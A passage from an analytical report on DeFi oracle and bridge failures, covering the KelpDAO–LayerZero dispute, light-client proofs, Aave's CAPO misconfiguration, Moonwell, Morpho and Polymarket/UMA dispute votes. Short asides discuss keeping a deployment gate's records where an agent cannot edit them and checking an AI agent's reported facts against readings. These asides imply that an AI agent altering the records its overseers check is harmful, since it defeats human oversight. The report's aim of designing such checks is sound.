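KelpDAO replied on April 20 that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, and on May 5 it published a longer rebuttal. The rebuttal included screenshots in which an alleged LayerZero employee approved the setup, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. It also described eight meetings over about two and a half years in which nobody from LayerZero called the setup a serious risk, according to Unchained's *Kelp DAO Claims LayerZero Approved the Setup It Blamed*.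 The rebuttal added that the setup was common, with about 47% of some 2,665 active application contracts on LayerZero requiring only one verifier.

LayerZero replied that its defaults used several verifiers on almost all routes (reproduced in cryptonewz, 2026). It said that where a template showed only one, that one was a dummy that rejects every message, so developers had to choose real verifiers before launch. A researcher known as Banteg said he couldn't prove which setup KelpDAO had started with. According to Unchained, he also observed that LayerZero's default was the same arrangement the company's post-mortem criticised.

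The dispute is partly over the word "default", which can mean the setting that applies when a developer chooses nothing, the example in a beginner's guide, or what most people do. The main claims could also all be true. KelpDAO could have gone from two verifiers to one, copied an example from the documentation and had an employee's approval. Outsiders can check changes to the settings because the blockchain records them, but they must rely on the companies' accounts of the meetings.

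In a public apology on May 8, LayerZero (2026) said it had "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, and that it had not kept track of what the verifier was securing. It didn't withdraw its criticism of KelpDAO. Either company could have prevented the theft. KelpDAO made the final decision on how many verifiers to require. LayerZero ran the nodes that failed, and because the setting was public, it could have seen that it was the only signer and refused. Many other applications used the same setup, so it is hard to call KelpDAO reckless, but the setup was still unsafe. Most applications with one verifier were never robbed, because the number of verifiers has less effect on whether a breach occurs than on how much is lost when one does.

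LayerZero also argued that its design had contained the damage, because each application chooses its own security and only one lost money. That is partly fair, since applications that required a second, independent verifier were protected. But any other application that relied on LayerZero's verifier alone for messages from Unichain was exposed to the same false answers, and may have escaped because KelpDAO's contract held more money.

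LayerZero's verifier no longer signs messages for applications that require no other verifier. Before it signs, several independent nodes must agree, and these must differ in provider, hosting and location. The company is writing a second version of the verifier's software and plans to require both versions to approve each message. It said in May that it was moving its default settings to five required verifiers where possible and at least three elsewhere. The contracts haven't changed, so an application can still rely on a single verifier from another company. An application could also meet LayerZero's new requirement by adding a second verifier that reads from the same nodes as the first.

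KelpDAO moved rsETH to Chainlink's bridge system. That system requires at least 16 independent node operators to validate a transfer, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*. An attacker would have to deceive many more parties, unless the operators get their data about the other chain from the same few providers.

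### Proving the burn to the contract

A bridge's contract can check the other chain's records itself, rather than rely on someone else to report whether a burn took place. Such a contract is called a light client. It stores only a short summary of each block, called the header, instead of the whole chain.

Each header contains a fingerprint of all the transactions in the block. The fingerprints come from a hash function, *H*, which turns any data into a short string in such a way that nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result. For a block with four transactions, the chain hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₄, and then combines them in pairs:

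root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)).

To prove that the third transaction is in the block, someone gives the contract that transaction together with *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The contract computes the remaining hashes and compares the final one with the root in the header. The proof stays short as blocks grow, because each extra hash doubles the number of transactions the block can hold. Ten hashes are enough for a block of 1,000 transactions.

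Before releasing tokens, the light client in *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) checks that the header belongs to the chain of headers it has already verified under the other chain's own rules, and that the hashes lead from the transaction to the root in that header. Somebody still has to deliver the headers and proofs, but that person can only withhold them, not forge them. On April 18 the altered nodes could have sent a deliverer any false data, but without a burn in a valid Unichain block, no set of hashes would have led to the right root.

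Checking every header on a blockchain is slow and costs fees. *Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) explains that an ordinary Bitcoin light client has to download and check each 80-byte header. With a validity proof, another computer checks the chain and produces a short mathematical proof that it did so correctly. The light client checks only the proof and doesn't need to trust the computer that made it.

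Both methods depend on the code that checks the proofs. On April 13, five days before the KelpDAO theft, a bridge called Hyperbridge accepted an invalid proof because of a flaw in this code. Samiha and colleagues report that the attacker created about a billion unbacked tokens, though the realised loss was only about $2.5 million. The failure resembles the Bonzo case, in which the verifier accepted a signature made of zeros.

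A valid proof can also be old or already used. *Understanding Verification Vulnerabilities in Cross-chain Bridges* (2026) describes contracts that accept outdated records or signatures from former validators. In another example, someone could submit the same proof of a real burn in different encodings, and the contract treated each as a new request, so the bridge could pay for the burn more than once.

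Users must also trust whoever gave the light client its first header and whoever can replace its code. They depend on the other chain's validators too, because if enough of them conspire, they can produce a block with a false burn that passes every check. Some chains also take a long time to settle. Unichain, for example, reports its results to Ethereum, where others have about a week to dispute them. A bridge that waits for the dispute period to end is safer than one that relies on a company's signature, but many users would rather have their tokens in minutes.

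These proofs work because a burn is an entry in a blockchain, so a contract can check it against that chain's rules. They can't show that a market price is fair or that a software test was any good.

A monitor that queries the approvals database separately may see one approval while the deployment gate receives two. The gate should therefore save the exact answers it received with each decision, in a place the agent can't edit, and the monitor should compare them with another source. Ahmadvand and colleagues built a similar safeguard into an AI agent that inspects bridges. The agent must cite a recorded reading for every fact it reports, and a separate program rejects any fact that the reading doesn't support.

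## A safety limit that caused the losses: Aave, March 2026

On March 10, 2026, liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH, worth some $26 million, from 34 accounts on the lending service Aave whose loans were in good order. No attacker was involved. A program had updated the settings of a safety limit meant to block manipulated prices, and for about four hours the limit held the token's reported value roughly 2.85% below the correct one. Even a loose limit on price changes would have blocked the false prices at Bonzo Lend and Ostium, but a limit with the wrong settings can itself cause losses.

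### A cap on the exchange rate

Lido, a service that stakes ether, issues wstETH. Staking means locking up ether to help run Ethereum in return for rewards, which slowly raise the amount of ether that each wstETH represents. This exchange rate was about 1.157 ether in February 2024 and 1.229 in March 2026. Aave multiplies it by the price of ether to get the price of wstETH, so a trader can't distort that price by buying wstETH on a thin market, as Eisenberg did with MNGO.

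Anyone who could falsify the exchange rate could still make collateral look more valuable than it was. BGD, the company that then maintained Aave's lending code, proposed a defence on Aave's public forum that relied on staking rewards accumulating slowly. The wstETH rate had been growing by 3% to 5% a year, so a sudden jump of 20% was very unlikely to be genuine. In the replies, the founder of another staking project warned that a single private account could set the rate for two similar tokens at will.

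The defence is called the Correlated-Asset Price Oracle, or CAPO. It stores an exchange rate *S*, the date *T* to which that rate belongs, and a maximum yearly growth *g*. With time measured in years, the highest rate it accepts is

cap = *S* + *S* × *g* × (*now* − *T*).

Aave then uses the live rate or the cap, whichever is lower. Suppose the stored rate is 1.2000, dated 30 days ago, and the maximum growth is 9% a year. The cap is then 1.2089. If the live rate is 1.2030, Aave uses 1.2030. If somebody pushes the live rate to 1.8000, Aave uses 1.2089, so the manipulator gains very little.

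Rewards arrive in steps, so an ordinary step just after the stored date could look like impossibly fast growth. The code's documentation, BGD Labs' *Aave Correlated-assets price oracle (CAPO)*, therefore suggests storing a rate at least about seven days old.

### Half of a correction

BGD had recommended replacing the stored rate every month or two. Nobody had done so for wstETH on Ethereum for over a year, according to a follow-up to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*. Chaos Labs was a contractor that managed risk settings for Aave, and its software was about to take over these updates. The *Risk Agents maintenance proposal*, which switched the software on, gave as its reason that the cap drifts from the real exchange rate when the settings stay the same for long periods.

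According to the original *Post-Mortem*, the software calculated that the stored rate should rise by 6.1%, from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. Aave allowed the software to raise the stored rate by at most 3% every three days, so the new value could be no higher than 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919. The date had no matching limit, and the software set it to seven days earlier, as if the whole correction had gone through.

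| | Before the update | Intended | What the contract stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Stored date | Over a year old | 7 days old | 7 days old |
| Resulting cap | Far above the true rate | About 1.230 | About 1.194 |

Seven days of permitted growth added only about 0.002 to the stored rate. The cap came to 1.1939 while the true rate was about 1.229, and Aave used the lower figure.

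The new rate and date were each plausible, but the rate did not match the date. Lido's rate had last been 1.1919 in early 2025. If the software had stored that date, the cap would have been loose, at above 1.30, but it would not have caused any liquidations.

An error of 2.85% matters only to borrowers with very thin margins, and Aave has many of them. Aave's E-Mode lets people borrow unusually large amounts against a closely related asset, such as ether against wstETH. Some use the loan to buy more wstETH and borrow again, which multiplies their staking rewards. Suppose Aave permits liquidation once the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral's reported value. A borrower who owes 93 ether against wstETH worth 100 ether is safe. If the reported value falls to 97.15 ether, the debt limit falls to about 92.3 ether, and anyone may liquidate the loan.

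LlamaRisk, Aave's other risk contractor, reconstructed the timing in *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026). Aave's token holders, who govern the service by vote, had authorised the software, and it made its first update about two hours after the authorisation took effect. Automated liquidators carried out 47 liquidations within two minutes, and the wrong price lasted another four hours. LlamaRisk found that every affected loan had been above the threshold just before the update.

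The liquidation rule would therefore have refused all 47 if it had used the true exchange rate, so the fault was in the reported facts. The live rate from Lido was correct and CAPO's formula worked as written, but CAPO's settings were wrong. In the introduction's terms, the reported state *r* included these settings (the stored rate, its date and the maximum growth) as well as the live rate, and somebody had to keep all four correct.

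### Reimbursement and repairs

Most of the $26 million went to pay off the borrowers' own debts, so they lost far less than that, and lenders lost nothing. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) puts the borrowers' loss at about 512 ether, or roughly $1 million. About 383 ether came from liquidators receiving collateral at too low a price, and the rest was the bonus that Aave pays for liquidating a loan.

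TokenLogic, a contractor that works on Aave's finances, proposed the next day that Aave's treasury repay the borrowers in full. Aave had already recovered about 142 ether from a company that assembles Ethereum blocks and 13 ether in fees, and BGD negotiated the return of another 42 from one of the traders who had profited. That left about 317 ether for the treasury to pay. One participant in the discussion supported the refund but argued that the responsible contractor should repay the treasury, because contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test their work properly. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the software, but the plan it described used only recovered money and Aave's treasury.

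The immediate repair was to stop almost all new borrowing of wstETH and correct the settings by hand. Chaos Labs also planned to change how the software chooses the date when the rate can move only part of the way. The software would pick the date that, combined with the partial rate, gives the same cap as the full correction. On March 10, that date would have been a little over four months old. The software could not have used the real date of the 1.1919 rate, because the contract rejects dates more than 180 days old, according to a list of its rules that LlamaRisk (2026) published in April.

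That list also shows which errors the designers had in mind. For example, the stored rate may not exceed the live rate, which prevents one obvious way of setting the cap too high. No rule checks whether the resulting cap is too low compared with the live rate. BGD's documentation describes the checks as basic, because BGD expected a trusted party to make the changes and further layers to add stricter limits. The 3% restriction was one of those layers, and it made a correct update harmful.

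Chaos Labs maintained that the incident revealed only a mismatch between CAPO and the company's software, not a design flaw in either. LlamaRisk argued more convincingly in its *Post-Mortem* (2026), a response in the same forum thread, that the 3% restriction was public and fixed, so software that prepares updates for that contract should have taken it into account. LlamaRisk added that the failure was entirely predictable. Anyone who had run the update on a copy of the blockchain, or compared the new cap with the live rate, would have seen the problem before it caused losses. Chaos Labs said it would add the comparison with the live rate.

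Rekt's *Aave* repeats a report that the software had produced a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before it was connected to the contract. This remains uncertain because Rekt's authors are anonymous and Chaos Labs' published explanations don't mention it.

LlamaRisk also complained that outsiders could see the settings on the blockchain but not the code that calculated them. It asked for the power to approve changes in advance, and got it in April, mainly because Chaos Labs stopped working for Aave. The automatic updates ended on April 8, and LlamaRisk (2026) reported that each manual change now needs signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that leads Aave's development. Requiring a second signature can catch a bad update, but it doesn't help if nobody makes an update when one is needed.

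### Limits that are too tight or too loose

The old cap for wstETH had the opposite problem. It was so far above the true rate that it gave little protection, though this did no visible damage because nobody attacked.

CAPO's cap loosens as its stored rate ages because it permits faster growth than actually occurs. Chaos Labs' July 2025 proposal, *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, puts permitted growth for wstETH at 9.68% a year and real growth at about 3.1%. With monthly updates, the cap stays within about 0.7% of the true rate. By the same arithmetic, the gap is 6.4% when the stored rate is one year old and 12.4% when it is two years old. If borrowers may owe up to 95% of their collateral's reported value, lenders stay covered only while the reported value is no more than 5.3% too high. After about ten months without an update, the cap no longer guarantees this.

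By late April, LlamaRisk had found 21 caps on Aave that were already too loose or soon would be. The oldest stored rate was 810 days old, and the caps were roughly 4% to 52% above the true rates. If a cap was 52% too high and liquidation began at 94% of reported value, a debt could reach 143% of the collateral's true value before anyone could liquidate it. This worst case would require someone to falsify the exchange rate first. LlamaRisk had pointed out in reply to the 2025 proposal that a loose cap increases lenders' losses from a successful attack but doesn't create the attack.

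A tight cap causes the opposite problem, because some sudden increases are real. A one-time distribution of rewards abruptly raised the exchange rate of another staking token, ezETH. A cap with no room for this would have undervalued every borrower's collateral. LlamaRisk gave the example of a token whose yield climbs from 10% to 30% a year. The restrictions on updates let the maximum growth change by only a tenth of its current value every three days, so raising it from, say, 12% to 30% would take ten updates over 27 days.

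The restriction on the stored rate involves the same choice. Chaos Labs had originally proposed a maximum change of 5% every 14 days. Under that rule, the faulty update would have produced a cap about 1% too low instead of 2.85%, and borrowers with margins between those two figures would have kept their collateral. But the rule would also have let a hijacked program make a bigger change at once. Over a month, the 5% rule is the stricter one if nothing else limits the changes, because three steps of 5% compound to less than 16%, while ten steps of 3% compound to 34%. How tight a limit is therefore depends on how long the attacker can continue and how soon somebody notices.

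No setting removes both kinds of error, and false alarms will usually outnumber real attacks because attacks are rare. A check that runs daily on each of 20 tokens and wrongly flags one genuine rate in 1,000 will raise about seven false alarms a year. If someone manipulates one of the rates every five years, there will be about 36 false alarms for each real one. A contract should therefore respond to alarms in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as refusing new loans for an hour rather than liquidating existing ones.

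### Whether to pause liquidations

After the incident, a participant in the forum thread suggested that Aave pause liquidations when it detects an abnormal drop in the capped rate. Chaos Labs replied that the cap must be allowed to go below the live rate, or it could not reject a manipulated price. If an attacker raises the live rate from 1.23 to 1.80, a cap of 1.24 has to override it. A rule that the cap may never be lower than the live rate would disable this protection during such an attack. Chaos Labs feared that a pause could interfere similarly, but it was discussing other safeguards with BGD.

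The argument rules out a simple ban on low caps, but it is a weaker objection to a pause. During an attack, the live rate jumps while the cap stays the same, whereas on March 10 the cap dropped while the live rate held steady. A contract can distinguish the two cases by comparing each figure with its value an hour earlier, and it could reject any update that puts the cap below a live rate that has been steady for days.

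The cap also need not take effect at the same speed for new and existing loans. It has to apply to new loans immediately, because an attacker who can borrow against a false price will be gone within minutes. For existing loans, a contract could wait an hour before permitting liquidations that only the cap makes possible. If wstETH really lost value, the live rate would fall, and ordinary liquidations would go ahead without delay. The wait would put lenders at risk mainly if someone inflated the live rate while the collateral was losing value. That risk seems worth accepting to protect borrowers from a bad setting, but an hour would not have been enough in March, when the correction took four hours.

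A pause is easier to justify for wstETH than for a token that should always be worth one dollar. When BGD first proposed CAPO, participants also warned about rates that were falsely low, and BGD postponed a lower limit to a later version. Gauntlet, another risk company, advised against a lower limit for dollar tokens. If such a token really loses its value, lenders need liquidation to start at once, and a rule that treats the fall as an error would leave them with the loss.

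Pauses also need upkeep. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces*, a finding from its review of a different service, describes a pause triggered by the number of tokens moved. When the token's price changes, the same threshold is worth a different amount of money, and someone has to reset it. Zellic also warned that a person with enough capital could deliberately trigger the pause and delay other people's funds.

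### Moonwell: a price with a missing step

A month before the Aave incident, Moonwell, another lending service, valued cbETH, Coinbase's version of staked ether, at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. The dollar price of cbETH is its exchange rate, about 1.12 ether, multiplied by the dollar price of ether. An update to Moonwell's settings left out the multiplication, according to cryptonewz. A cap like CAPO's would not have helped, because it only stops prices that are too high.

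Lenders at Moonwell fared worse than those at Aave because the price error was much larger. If a borrower owed $1,000 against one cbETH, a liquidator could repay about a dollar at the false price and receive the whole token, leaving the other $999 of debt without collateral. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in debts that nobody was likely to repay. According to a recovery proposal summarised by MEXC (2026), some 181 borrowers had net losses of a further $2.68 million. The proposal offered them about $310,000 at once and the rest from future income over 12 months.

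Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, is listed as co-author of the code change that introduced the error. How much of the blame belongs to the model is less clear. The contributions listed in Rekt's *Moonwell* include checks on number formats and error handling, which don't show who chose the wrong price configuration. An automated reviewer commented on the change, a person approved it, and token holders cast 99.1% of their votes in favour. A security auditor who had first blamed the model later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had already suffered two other oracle failures in the previous six months.

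Nearly the same test as at Aave would have caught this error. Before switching to the new settings, someone could have calculated the price under both the old and new settings and refused the change if the two prices differed by more than a few percent. This test works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code.

Correcting the price took days because any change to the oracle required a vote and a waiting period, five days in total. Such delays give users time to notice a malicious change, but at Moonwell the delay kept the wrong price in place. To limit the harm from a wrong price, a service can let a small group halt liquidations for one token immediately, while still requiring the full delay for any new price.

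### reUSD: a thin market reported as designed

On August 25, 2026, liquidators closed $36.1 million of loans in about 14 minutes on Morpho, a lending service, after a price fell by 2.8%. The drop was almost the same size as at Aave, but Morpho was using the settings the designers had chosen, and the feed reported accurately.

The collateral was a claim on reUSD, a token that earns interest. Pendle, an exchange, splits such tokens into a principal token, which pays out the original asset on a fixed date, and a yield token, which pays the income until then. When buyers bid up the yield token, the price of the principal token falls. The Defiant's *Pendle Oracle Move Liquidates $36 Million* reports that one account bought yield tokens in a pool holding about $9 million. Borrowers in the main Morpho market had borrowed $52 million against the principal tokens, and many of them had less than 3%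 to spare before liquidation.

Morpho's feed for this market used the lower of a 15-minute average of the market price and a fixed curve that rises to the full value by the payout date. CAPO also takes the lower of two values. As with the two quotes for NSTR, taking the lower value protects lenders, who lost nothing on Morpho, but lets one low value hurt borrowers, whether it comes from a bad setting or a thin market.

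Pendle said the oracle had "functioned as intended". It is unclear whether anyone moved the price on purpose. An independent analyst concluded that the buyer of the yield tokens was also the main liquidator and had made at least $360,000. The company behind reUSD said it was investigating, and none of the companies involved has said that manipulation took place. The liquidations were valid under Morpho's rules whatever the buyer's motive.

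Using only the fixed curve would have prevented them. But *Congratulations, Your Oracle Works. reUSD and Morpho Liquidations* (2026), by Webacy, a company that sells risk monitoring, points out that if reUSD itself failed, the curve would keep rising and people could borrow good money against a damaged asset. Something similar had happened in March, when a lending market kept a fixed price of $1.13 for a token from a service called Resolv while the token traded at $0.63. One lending service alone was left with more than $10 million in unpaid debt.

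Webacy suggests a waiting period before a low market price takes effect, provided the contract restricts new borrowing in the meantime. Otherwise, borrowers could use the delay to take out loans at a price already known to be doubtful. Webacy also proposes tying total lending to how much of the collateral people could sell. This would have addressed the main weakness, since the lending market had grown far larger than the pool that priced it. A user had pointed out the market's size on Morpho's forum eight days earlier. But a limit based on the pool's depth is correct only while the pool stays that deep, so the contract or its managers must keep measuring it.

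The deployment gate's settings can become outdated in the same way. Suppose the gate blocks any release that is more than 10% slower than a stored baseline. If the software has become twice as fast since the baseline was measured, a release could lose nearly all of that improvement and still pass. If the team has since added a necessary but slow security check, the gate may block every good release. The team should store each baseline with its date and software version, and replace all three together. It should also test new settings on past releases before they take effect.

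## Reports that can be disputed or put to a vote: BonqDAO, 2023, and Polymarket, 2025

Aave's cap could be used to check an exchange rate because staking rewards grow at a fairly steady pace, but no formula can determine whether two governments have reached an agreement. For such questions, some oracles accept an answer from anyone who posts a deposit, allow time for others to dispute it, and settle disputes by a vote of token holders. In 2023 the lending service BonqDAO lost money because its smart contract acted on a false price before anyone could dispute it. On the betting site Polymarket, a dispute went to a vote in March 2025, and many users believe the voters chose the wrong answer.

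### Deposits, challenges and votes

Polymarket gets its answers from an oracle called UMA. A proposer submits an answer with a deposit, which starts a challenge period. This period lasts from two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can dispute it by posting a deposit too. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward. UMA is an "optimistic" oracle because it assumes that an unchallenged answer is right. According to UMA, it settles 99.8% of requests without a vote.

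People who have staked UMA's token vote on disputes. They vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins once holders of 65% of all staked tokens support it. Those who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the majority. Whoever loses the dispute forfeits the deposit, and part of it goes to the winner.

A voter therefore profits by matching the majority, whether or not it is right. The design relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Secret ballots make it harder to copy other people's votes. But voters debate disputes in a chat group before voting, so a large holder can still tell the others which answer to expect.

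### What a false answer must cost

According to UMA, the system is safe only if corrupting the answer costs more than the false answer earns. A made-up numerical example shows how hard this condition is to meet.

Suppose a false answer would earn its proposer $100,000 and the deposit is $1,000. If a challenge comes with probability *q* and always leads to the right answer, the expected profit from lying is

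(1 − *q*) × $100,000 − *q* × $1,000.

Lying pays unless *q* is above about 99%. If the false answer would earn $10 million, *q* has to be above 99.99%. A small deposit deters lying only when a challenge is almost certain, so somebody has to check the answers. If a successful challenger receives $500 and one answer in 1,000 is false, checking earns an average of 50 cents per answer, which would hardly pay for a person's time. People who stand to lose money from a false answer have a better reason to check.

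Suppose the dispute reaches a vote, and holders have staked 10 million tokens worth $2 each. Controlling 65% of them takes tokens worth $13 million. The attacker still owns those tokens afterwards, so the attack costs only the value they lose, which is almost nothing if the price hardly moves. UMA expects its token to fall sharply after a corrupt vote, and makes stakers wait a week to withdraw so that they cannot sell first. If the price drops by 40%, the attacker loses $5.2 million, and the attack is profitable only if the false answer earns more than that.

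The same tokens vote on every dispute, so an attacker could earn $10 million from ten false answers worth $1 million each, against a single loss of $5.2 million. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that a fall in the token's price has no fixed relation to the profit from a particular false answer and does not compensate the people who lost their bets.

### BonqDAO: a report used before anyone could dispute it

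BonqDAO, on the Polygon blockchain, made loans by creating BEUR, a token meant to be worth one euro. It accepted the token WALBT as collateral and took its price from Tellor, an oracle that lets anyone with a deposit report a price and lets others dispute it. According to Halborn, on February 1, 2023, someone posted the minimum deposit of 10 Tellor tokens and reported a price of $4.5 billion for one WALBT. BonqDAO's contract then created 100 million BEUR against a tenth of a WALBT. A later report put the price near zero, which forced the liquidation of 32 loans, and the attacker ended up with the collateral.

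BonqDAO traced the loss to one line of its code, which read the newest report instead of one at least 20 minutes old. The contract treated a new report as final, which left no time to dispute it through Tellor. With the delay, the false price would have been public for 20 minutes before the contract could use it, and a price of $4.5 billion is easy to notice. The delay would have protected the contract only if somebody was watching and the contract ignored reports under dispute. It would also have made every price at least 20 minutes out of date, a drawback it shares with averaging.

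BlockSec put more of the blame on the size of the deposit, which would have been worth only $10,000 even at a deliberately high $1,000 per Tellor token. But to deter the theft by itself, a deposit would have had to be larger than everything the thief could gain, and few honest reporters would lock up that much to deliver a price. A delay lets a service use smaller deposits, because disputes can stop a false report before anyone profits from it.

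The usual figure for the loss is about $120 million. *BonqDAO Suffers a $120 Million Loss Through Price Oracle Manipulation* (2023) breaks this down into $108 million of BEUR and $12 million of WALBT, at quoted prices. Nobody could have sold that much of either. BEUR traded in a few small pools, and the attacker drained five of them for about $537,000 in dollar tokens and smaller amounts of other currencies. The attacker or other people also exchanged BEUR for collateral from 33 more loans, while BonqDAO wrongly believed it had halted such exchanges. After that, the remaining BEUR was worthless because nobody was left to trade it with.

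BonqDAO estimated the total loss at $1.85 million. BonqDAO had reasons to prefer a low figure, but BlockSec's tracing supports the estimate. The attacker moved 1,105 ether, then worth about $1.8 million, through a service that hides where money came from. The owners of the seized WALBT might count their losses differently, because each could have sold a modest holding at close to the quoted price, whereas selling more than 100 million tokens at once would have driven the price down. The $1.85 million estimate is the relevant figure for comparing the cost of a false report with its profit.

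### The Ukraine mineral deal market

Polymarket's customers buy shares in possible answers to a question. A share in the right answer pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. One question in early 2025 was whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the implied chance of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although there was no official agreement. Someone had proposed "yes" as the answer, which required a $750 deposit. Someone else disputed it, and the token holders voted "yes".

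Many users suspected a large holder of UMA tokens. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identifies a "yes" voter with more than 1.3 million tokens, a holding that would have cost over $2 million to build. Trading in the market totaled about $7 million, counting a share again each time somebody resold it, and the largest winner made just over $55,000. The holder would have lost more than that if the token's price had fallen by less than 3%, and had begun buying over a year earlier, so it seems unlikely that anyone built the position for this one bet. The vote may still have been dishonest, because someone who already owns the tokens and expects their price to hold risks very little by voting for a false answer.

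Other voters may have feared the penalty for being in the minority. The survey *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) gives this market as an example of how large holders who commit early to a wrong answer can make others afraid to vote for the correct one.

UMA's supporters said that the oracle had worked as intended. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the market had resolved against its users' expectations, but paid no refunds because it said this was not a "market failure". That position is defensible under the rules, which make the winning vote the official answer. Liu and colleagues regard the case as a security failure because, under those rules, nobody independent of the voters could act on public evidence showing that there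 was no qualifying agreement.

### Who votes and who may propose

In October 2025, according to the prediction-market survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65%. With a threshold of 65%, the top five could have blocked any answer, and the top 13 could have imposed one. One person may own several wallets, so control could be even more concentrated.

A *Wall Street Journal* analysis from May 2026 linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. That doesn't show how often such a voter changed the result, since one voter with a small stake is enough for a dispute to be counted. One voter who admitted to voting with a stake defended the practice by arguing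 that the only people without a conflict of interest would be "morons". The argument has some merit because traders know the questions best, but courts don't let a well-informed litigant sit on the jury. People with large positions in ambiguous markets can still vote, though UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that they are "generally treated with suspicion".

The main reform so far lets Polymarket restrict who can propose answers in a market to a list of approved addresses. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed the new oracle contract, which Polymarket would manage, in July 2025, and UMA's token holders approved it on August 6. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) describes a version in which an address qualified with at least five proposals in six months and 95% accuracy. The list grew from 37 addresses in September to 177 in November. Anyone can still dispute an answer,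 and the token holders still have the final vote.

UMA reported 59% fewer incorrect proposals and 68% fewer disputes in the first month than in August. A comparison of two months can't separate the list's effect from changes in what people were betting on, but the list plausibly helped. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the disputes they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early, a mistake experienced proposers should make less often. A more patient proposer might also have prevented Polymarket's mineral deal dispute by waiting until the deadline had passed.

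The list has made proposing more concentrated than disputing. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) shows that in one group of markets, a single address made 66% of proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November, while the 64 disputes in November came from 39 addresses. First proposals in that group matched the final result more than 99.7% of the time in each of those months. This rate measures only agreement with the oracle, so a false proposal that the voters confirm counts as a match.

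### More disputes in 2026

Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had gone to arbitration by mid-May 2026, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket, quoted in Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, responds that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. Both figures can be right, because the number of markets has grown so much. But a low percentage is not very reassuring if the disputed markets are large, as some have been.

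Many of the disputes are about wording. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how traders who had bet $59 million on whether Polymarket's own US platform would launch that year disagreed in December over whether opening it to a few testers made it "live". In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran went into dispute after the two countries announced an interim agreement. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and nine token holders had half the voting power, according to Dina (2026) in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

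Two traders sued Polymarket in New York on July 3 over another disputed market, on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May. They allege that Polymarket wrongly settled it as "no", although Strategy had disclosed in a regulatory filing that it sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and 31 (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026). If they win, Polymarket could be liable for a decision it left to outsiders.

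### Whether people should decide at all

Critics of these votes often want a rule to replace them. The Defiant quotes one analyst who sees no legitimacy in the system until "deterministic settlement" takes over. A rule would work for a bet on the price of bitcoin, which a contract can settle from a data feed, but not for a bet on whether an agreement is permanent, because somebody would still have to supply that fact. Exact wording helps, such as naming the document that counts and where it must appear. But people are then betting on a narrower question than the one they wanted to bet on, and a real peace could fail to qualify because a signature is missing.

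Human judgement is slow as well as fallible. Settling a disputed answer takes two to four days. Bettors can wait that long, but a lender in a falling market cannot, so for prices it is more practical to ignore a disputed report and use another source than to wait for a vote.

Kalshi, Polymarket's regulated US rival, decides disputes itself. The investor Nic Carter thinks Polymarket should too, rather than leaving them to "mysterious, anonymous token holders". Customers would then have to trust one company, but they would know whom to complain to or sue. Token voting in principle spreads the decision among more people, but it makes it hard to hold any of them responsible.

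Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the vote but adds a trusted reviewer. Before voting on a market, token holders commit enough stake that the share needed to control the result is worth at least as much as a false answer could earn. With a 65% threshold and a possible gain of $10 million, they would together commit about $15.4 million (10 ÷ 0.65). Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can then pay a deposit to have it reviewed. The reviewer can take the stake of those who voted falsely and use it to compensate the losers, so false voters' losses no longer depend on how the token's price reacts.

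Voters also need a reason to take part. In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA records, rewards of about $120 or less were enough for 99% of the markets the scheme accepted, assuming a moderate cost of checking an answer. The guarantee assumes that the reviewer is always right and that each question has one correct answer, so it would have suited the mineral deal market much better than the dispute over "permanent".

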